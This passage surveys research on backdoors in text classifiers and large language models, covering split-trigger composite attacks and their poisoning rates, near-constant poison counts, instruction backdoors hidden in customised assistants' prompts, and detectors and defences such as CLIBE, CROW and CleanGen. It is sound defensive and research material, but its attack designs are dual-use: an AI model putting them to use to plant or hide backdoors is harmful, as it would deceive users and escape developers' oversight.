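Cleaning up a text's characters does not stop triggers made of ordinary words. Later attacks vary their triggers more than BadNL did, for example by rewriting each text in the style of poetry or adding a different machine-written sentence to each one. The triggered texts then have no word in common, so methods that try to reconstruct the trigger have little to recover.

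Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore search the model's weights with *CLIBE*, a detection method presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They collect ordinary texts that the suspect model confidently assigns to one label, such as "toxic". Then they slightly change the weights in one layer until the model assigns up to 80 of these texts to another label, such as "harmless". If the model has a backdoor, this change tends to activate the neurons that normally respond to the trigger, which switches the remaining texts to the new label too. The change has little consistent effect on those texts in a clean model.

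To measure this, CLIBE takes each remaining text and subtracts the highest score among the other labels from the new label's score. It sorts these margins into narrow ranges and computes their entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of margins in range i. H is 0 when all the margins fall into one range and about 2.08 when they are spread evenly over eight. CLIBE reports a backdoor when H is below 2.0. In one comparison, H was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a clean one.

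Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on over a thousand backdoored models with triggers based on machine-written sentences, style or sentence structure. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms, was above 0.90. PICCOLO, which tries to reconstruct trigger words, scored below 0.65 in most settings. CLIBE had the most trouble with sentence-structure triggers, finding 75% to 100% of these backdoors in the main tests but 58% when the trigger worked only on texts from a single class. The tests did not include BadNL's triggers, of which the change of tense is the closest to sentence structure.

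The team also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face. CLIBE flagged three, two of which behaved almost normally in further tests. The third, a toxicity detector with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts with machine-written additions. Zeng and colleagues suspect a backdoor but can't prove that someone planted it.

CLIBE needs access to the weights, which customers of an online service don't have. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) ask the model to explain each classification briefly and check how much of the explanation's wording comes from the input. A trigger can force a label that the text doesn't support, which leaves the model with little relevant text to cite. The check worked better than every other detector they tried against four attacks that insert words or sentences. They did not test attacks that change grammar or style,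 and an attacker who also trains the model to give convincing explanations can still evade the check.

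## Large language models: triggers split across a prompt, and backdoors written as instructions

A common word makes an inconspicuous trigger, but ordinary users will sometimes activate the backdoor by accident when they type it. An attacker can reduce this risk by requiring two common words, although two odd additions to one sentence are easier to notice than one. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), Huang, Zhao, Backes and colleagues therefore put the two words in different parts of the prompt.

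Many prompts for language models consist of an instruction, which describes the task, and an input, the text to work on. For example, a company that sorts customer messages by emotion might write one fixed instruction and add each message as the input. The composite attack hides one word, called a key, in each part. The backdoor is meant to activate only if both keys are present, each in its own part.

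In this threat model, the attacker trains the model and then publishes it or offers it as a service. The attacker can choose an instruction key that limits who is affected. For example, if the key is the name of a voice assistant, the backdoor will mostly activate in products built around that assistant.

Splitting the keys between the instruction and the input makes each part of the prompt look more normal. Huang and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text less predictable. On a dataset of emotional messages, one key in the instruction raised its perplexity by 505, while two keys raised it by 1,601. The advantage mostly disappears when a filter checks the whole prompt at once, where perplexity rose by 27 for split keys, 31 for two keys in the instruction and 22 for two keys in the input.

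### Why the model needs negative examples

The attacker fine-tunes the model on three kinds of examples. Clean examples have no keys and the correct answer. Positive examples have both keys in the right places and the attacker's answer. Negative examples have incomplete or misplaced keys, but still the correct answer. Training looks for the weights w that minimise the sum of three average losses:

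E[L(M(w, p), s)] + E[L(M(w, p₊), s₊)] + E[L(M(w, p₋), s)]

Here M is the model, p is a clean prompt and s is its correct answer. The positive prompt is p₊, the attacker's answer is s₊, and the negative prompt is p₋. L measures how far the model's answer is from the one in the training data. The third term penalises the model for giving the attacker's answer when the trigger is incomplete or in the wrong place.

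Without this term, the model can learn to respond to one key alone. If the two keys always appear together in training, either one predicts the attacker's answer as well as both do. Huang and colleagues showed this with LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and the Emotion dataset, which has 16,000 training messages in six classes. The target label was "joy". The table gives the percentage of test messages that the model labelled "joy" at a poisoning rate of 10%. All rows except the first exclude messages whose correct label is "joy".

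| Keys in the prompt | Positive examples only | With two negative sets | With five negative sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the right places | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Instruction key alone | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Input key alone | 100.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Both in the instruction | 95.2 | 44.3 | 1.4 |
| Both in the input | 100.0 | 22.6 | 1.7 |
| Both, but swapped | 94.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

When trained on positive examples only, the model reacted to the input key almost wherever it appeared, with or without the instruction key. The result was in effect an ordinary backdoor with a single trigger word.

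The first two negative sets each contain one key in its proper place. They trained the model not to respond to one key alone, but two keys in the same part of the prompt still often activated the backdoor. The team added three more sets, one with both keys in the instruction, one with both in the input, and one with the two keys swapped. This brought all the false triggered rates below 2%.

The number of negative sets grows quickly with the number of keys. A prompt with n parts and one key for each has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations, which is 2 for two parts, 6 for three and 14 for four. Misplaced keys add more. Huang and colleagues tested only two-part prompts and acknowledge that preventing every false activation would be hard with many parts.

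### What a poisoning rate of 3% leaves out

In the best-known result, the attack on LLaMA-7B succeeded 100% of the time on the Emotion dataset with 3% of the training data poisoned. Its false triggered rates were at most 2.06%, no higher than for a model without a backdoor, which wrongly answered "joy" on 2.2% to 3.0% of the same kinds of prompts. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs was 93.0%, compared with 92.0% for the model without a backdoor.

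At a rate of 1%, the attack success rate was 28.1%. The clean model already scored 16.5%, so the backdoor hardly worked.

These rates include only the positive examples. At a rate of 3%, the attacker adds 480 positive examples to 16,000 clean messages, plus five negative sets of 480 each. The total is 2,880 manipulated examples, equal to 18% of the clean data, which is hardly practical for someone who does not run the training.

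Leaving out many of the negative examples does not work either. With another model, GPT-J-6B, the instruction key alone activated the backdoor 3.4% of the time when each negative set was as large as the positive set, and 35.1% of the time when the team halved the negative sets.

A higher poisoning rate did not always make the attack more successful. On LLaMA-30B, the success rate fell from 96.5% at 3% poisoning to 50.3% at 5%, then rose to 100% at 10%. On BLOOM-7B, it fell from 94.5% to 76.7% between 3% and 5% poisoning, then recovered. Huang and colleagues suspect that these models learned too much from the negative examples and began to treat the keys as a sign to answer normally. Random differences between training runs could also be responsible. At 10% poisoning, the attack succeeded almost every time on all five models they tested with six to seven billion parameters, across three text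 datasets.

### Do larger models need more poison?

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack. LLaMA-7B reached a 100% success rate at a poisoning rate of 3% (480 positive examples), while LLaMA-13B needed 5% (800) and LLaMA-30B needed 10% (1,600) for similar results.

The evidence for this is thin because it comes from three models and one dataset, and LLaMA-30B had already reached 96.5% at 3% before its success rate collapsed. At 1%, the models ranked differently, with success rates of 28.1% for the smallest, 70.0% for the middle one and 50.8% for the largest. However, the two larger models had learned a cruder rule, so some incomplete or misplaced triggers activated the backdoor in up to 24% and 39% of cases.

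Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found instead that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger ones proportionally more text, as developers normally do. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

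They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

In the composite experiments, unlike those of Souly and colleagues, every model was fine-tuned on the same 16,000 messages. The number and the percentage of poisoned examples therefore always rose together, so the experiments can't show which of the two matters. The models also had to learn a more complicated condition, with two keys and five kinds of exceptions, than the single trigger used by Souly and colleagues, who leave open whether more complex backdoors need more data.

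For simple backdoors, their evidence is much stronger because it includes 72 models trained from scratch, with three runs for each setting. It suggests that measuring poisoned data as a percentage of the training data can make an attack on a large model look harder than it is. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers do before release. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

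### One key in a picture, one in a question

For language models that also accept images, Huang and colleagues used a red patch in the middle of the image as one key and a common word in the question as the other. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on both models and both datasets, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1.2%.

The model did not learn to require both keys as reliably as in the text experiments. The patch alone almost never activated the backdoor, but the word alone sometimes activated it in more than 60% of cases. More poisoned data reduced these errors. For LLaMA-7B on a dataset of questions about pictures, the false triggered rate for the word fell from 21.9% to 6.0% when the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all the false triggered rates were below 10%, a limit still well above the 1% to 2% in the table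 for text.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a meaningful word gives a language model a stronger signal than a plain red square. A user who happens to include the word in a question could therefore activate the backdoor without the patch.

### Defences that check the prompt

Because the attacker controls the training, Huang and colleagues tested only defences that a user can apply to the finished model's inputs. ONION removes each word in turn and treats it as a possible trigger if the text becomes much less surprising without it, as measured by perplexity. It filtered out none of the instruction keys and 12.1% of the input keys, presumably because common words in suitable positions don't stand out enough.

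IMBERT uses the model's attention scores, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each word, to find suspicious words and remove or mask them. The attack success rate stayed above 95% against this defense.

For images, the team adapted STRIP, which looks for predictions that stay the same after an image is blended with clean ones. It caught fewer than 30% of triggered inputs at a false alarm rate of 10%. The team blended the images but left the questions unchanged. A question about the weather, for instance, can get the same answer even after the image changes, so clean inputs look as suspicious as triggered ones.

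### Defences that change the model or its output

Two later methods do not need to find the keys. One of them, CROW, examines how a model's internal state changes from one layer to the next. These changes are fairly consistent for clean inputs, but a trigger tends to cause unusual jumps, so CROW fine-tunes the model to keep the changes consistent.

CleanGen runs a second model that the defender trusts alongside the suspect one. If the suspect model gives the next word a much higher probability than the trusted model does, such as 0.9 compared with 0.01, CleanGen treats the difference as a warning and uses the trusted model's output instead.

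At the University of Waterloo, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested both methods against the composite attack in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. Their backdoor made Llama-2-7B write negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Another language model rated how negative the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13 and the backdoored models averaged 0.21. CROW reduced this average to 0.15 and CleanGen to 0.14.

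These averages are hard to interpret because the attack was weak even without a defence. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the scores for the three topics were between 0.10 and 0.15, so there was practically no backdoor to remove. The models trained entirely on poisoned data are a better test. Both defences removed most of the effect in those models, lowering the average score from 0.33 to 0.14 with CROW and 0.15 with CleanGen.

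However, CROW made the model worse at other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original model answered 46% of the questions correctly, the backdoored models 44%, and the models repaired with CROW 40%. With CleanGen, the score was 46% again. But CleanGen needs enough memory for two models, and Das and colleagues used the clean original as the trusted model. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar model may not have such a good reference.

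*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares more defences in a benchmark that includes an attack called CTBA. It cites the composite paper as the source of CTBA, but its version puts three triggers into the same instruction, and it describes no negative examples with incomplete triggers. The results therefore apply to a related attack with several triggers, not to keys split across a prompt.

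On Llama-2-7B-Chat, CTBA made the model refuse harmless requests 82.2% of the time. CleanGen reduced this to 0.12% and CROW to 3.2%, while fine-tuning on 100 clean examples only reduced it to 37.7%.

The defences did much worse when the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 84.9% of the time without a defence, 53.5% with CleanGen and 88.4% with CROW. The benchmark's comparison of defences gives the undefended rate as 98.9%, but this matches the result for a different task exactly and is probably a copying error. Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed refusal is easy to recognise and suppress, whereas harmful answers vary with the request. Fine-tuning may also weaken the model's safety training. A defence that removes one kind of backdoor may fail against another with the same trigger.

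### Backdoors written as instructions

Instruction backdoors, by contrast, require no training. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues, including Backes, hid a conditional rule in a customised assistant's standing instructions, which its users normally can't see.

The rule can have one of three kinds of trigger. At the word level, it applies to texts that contain a particular word. At the syntax level, it applies to sentences that begin with a subordinate clause. At the semantic level, it applies to every text on a chosen topic, so the attacker does not have to alter the text.

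The team tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, on text classification. On a set of text messages, the word trigger worked every time with all six. The syntax trigger worked on GPT-4 85% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the dataset and target label. Topic triggers worked 89% to 100% of the time on encyclopedia texts, but one reached only 58.5% with GPT-4 on text messages, where guessing would give 50%. More capable models were generally more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. When the team placed the word-trigger instruction in a 1,084-word prompt, GPT-4 still followed it every time, while LLaMA2-7B did no better than chance.

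Zhang and colleagues proposed two defences. In the first, the provider has a language model check each sentence of the instructions for hidden conditions. When the team added the rule to 198 real prompts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found it in all of them, but they also flagged 5.8% and 7.7% of the clean prompts. Across three million customised assistants, even the lower rate would mean about 174,000 false alarms.

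In the second defence, the user adds a sentence telling the model to ignore the special instruction. This helped in most cases, but with GPT-3.5 it lowered the word trigger's success rate only from 99.8% to 98.5%. The added sentence also referred to the attacker's rule by its heading in the prompt, which a real user would not know.
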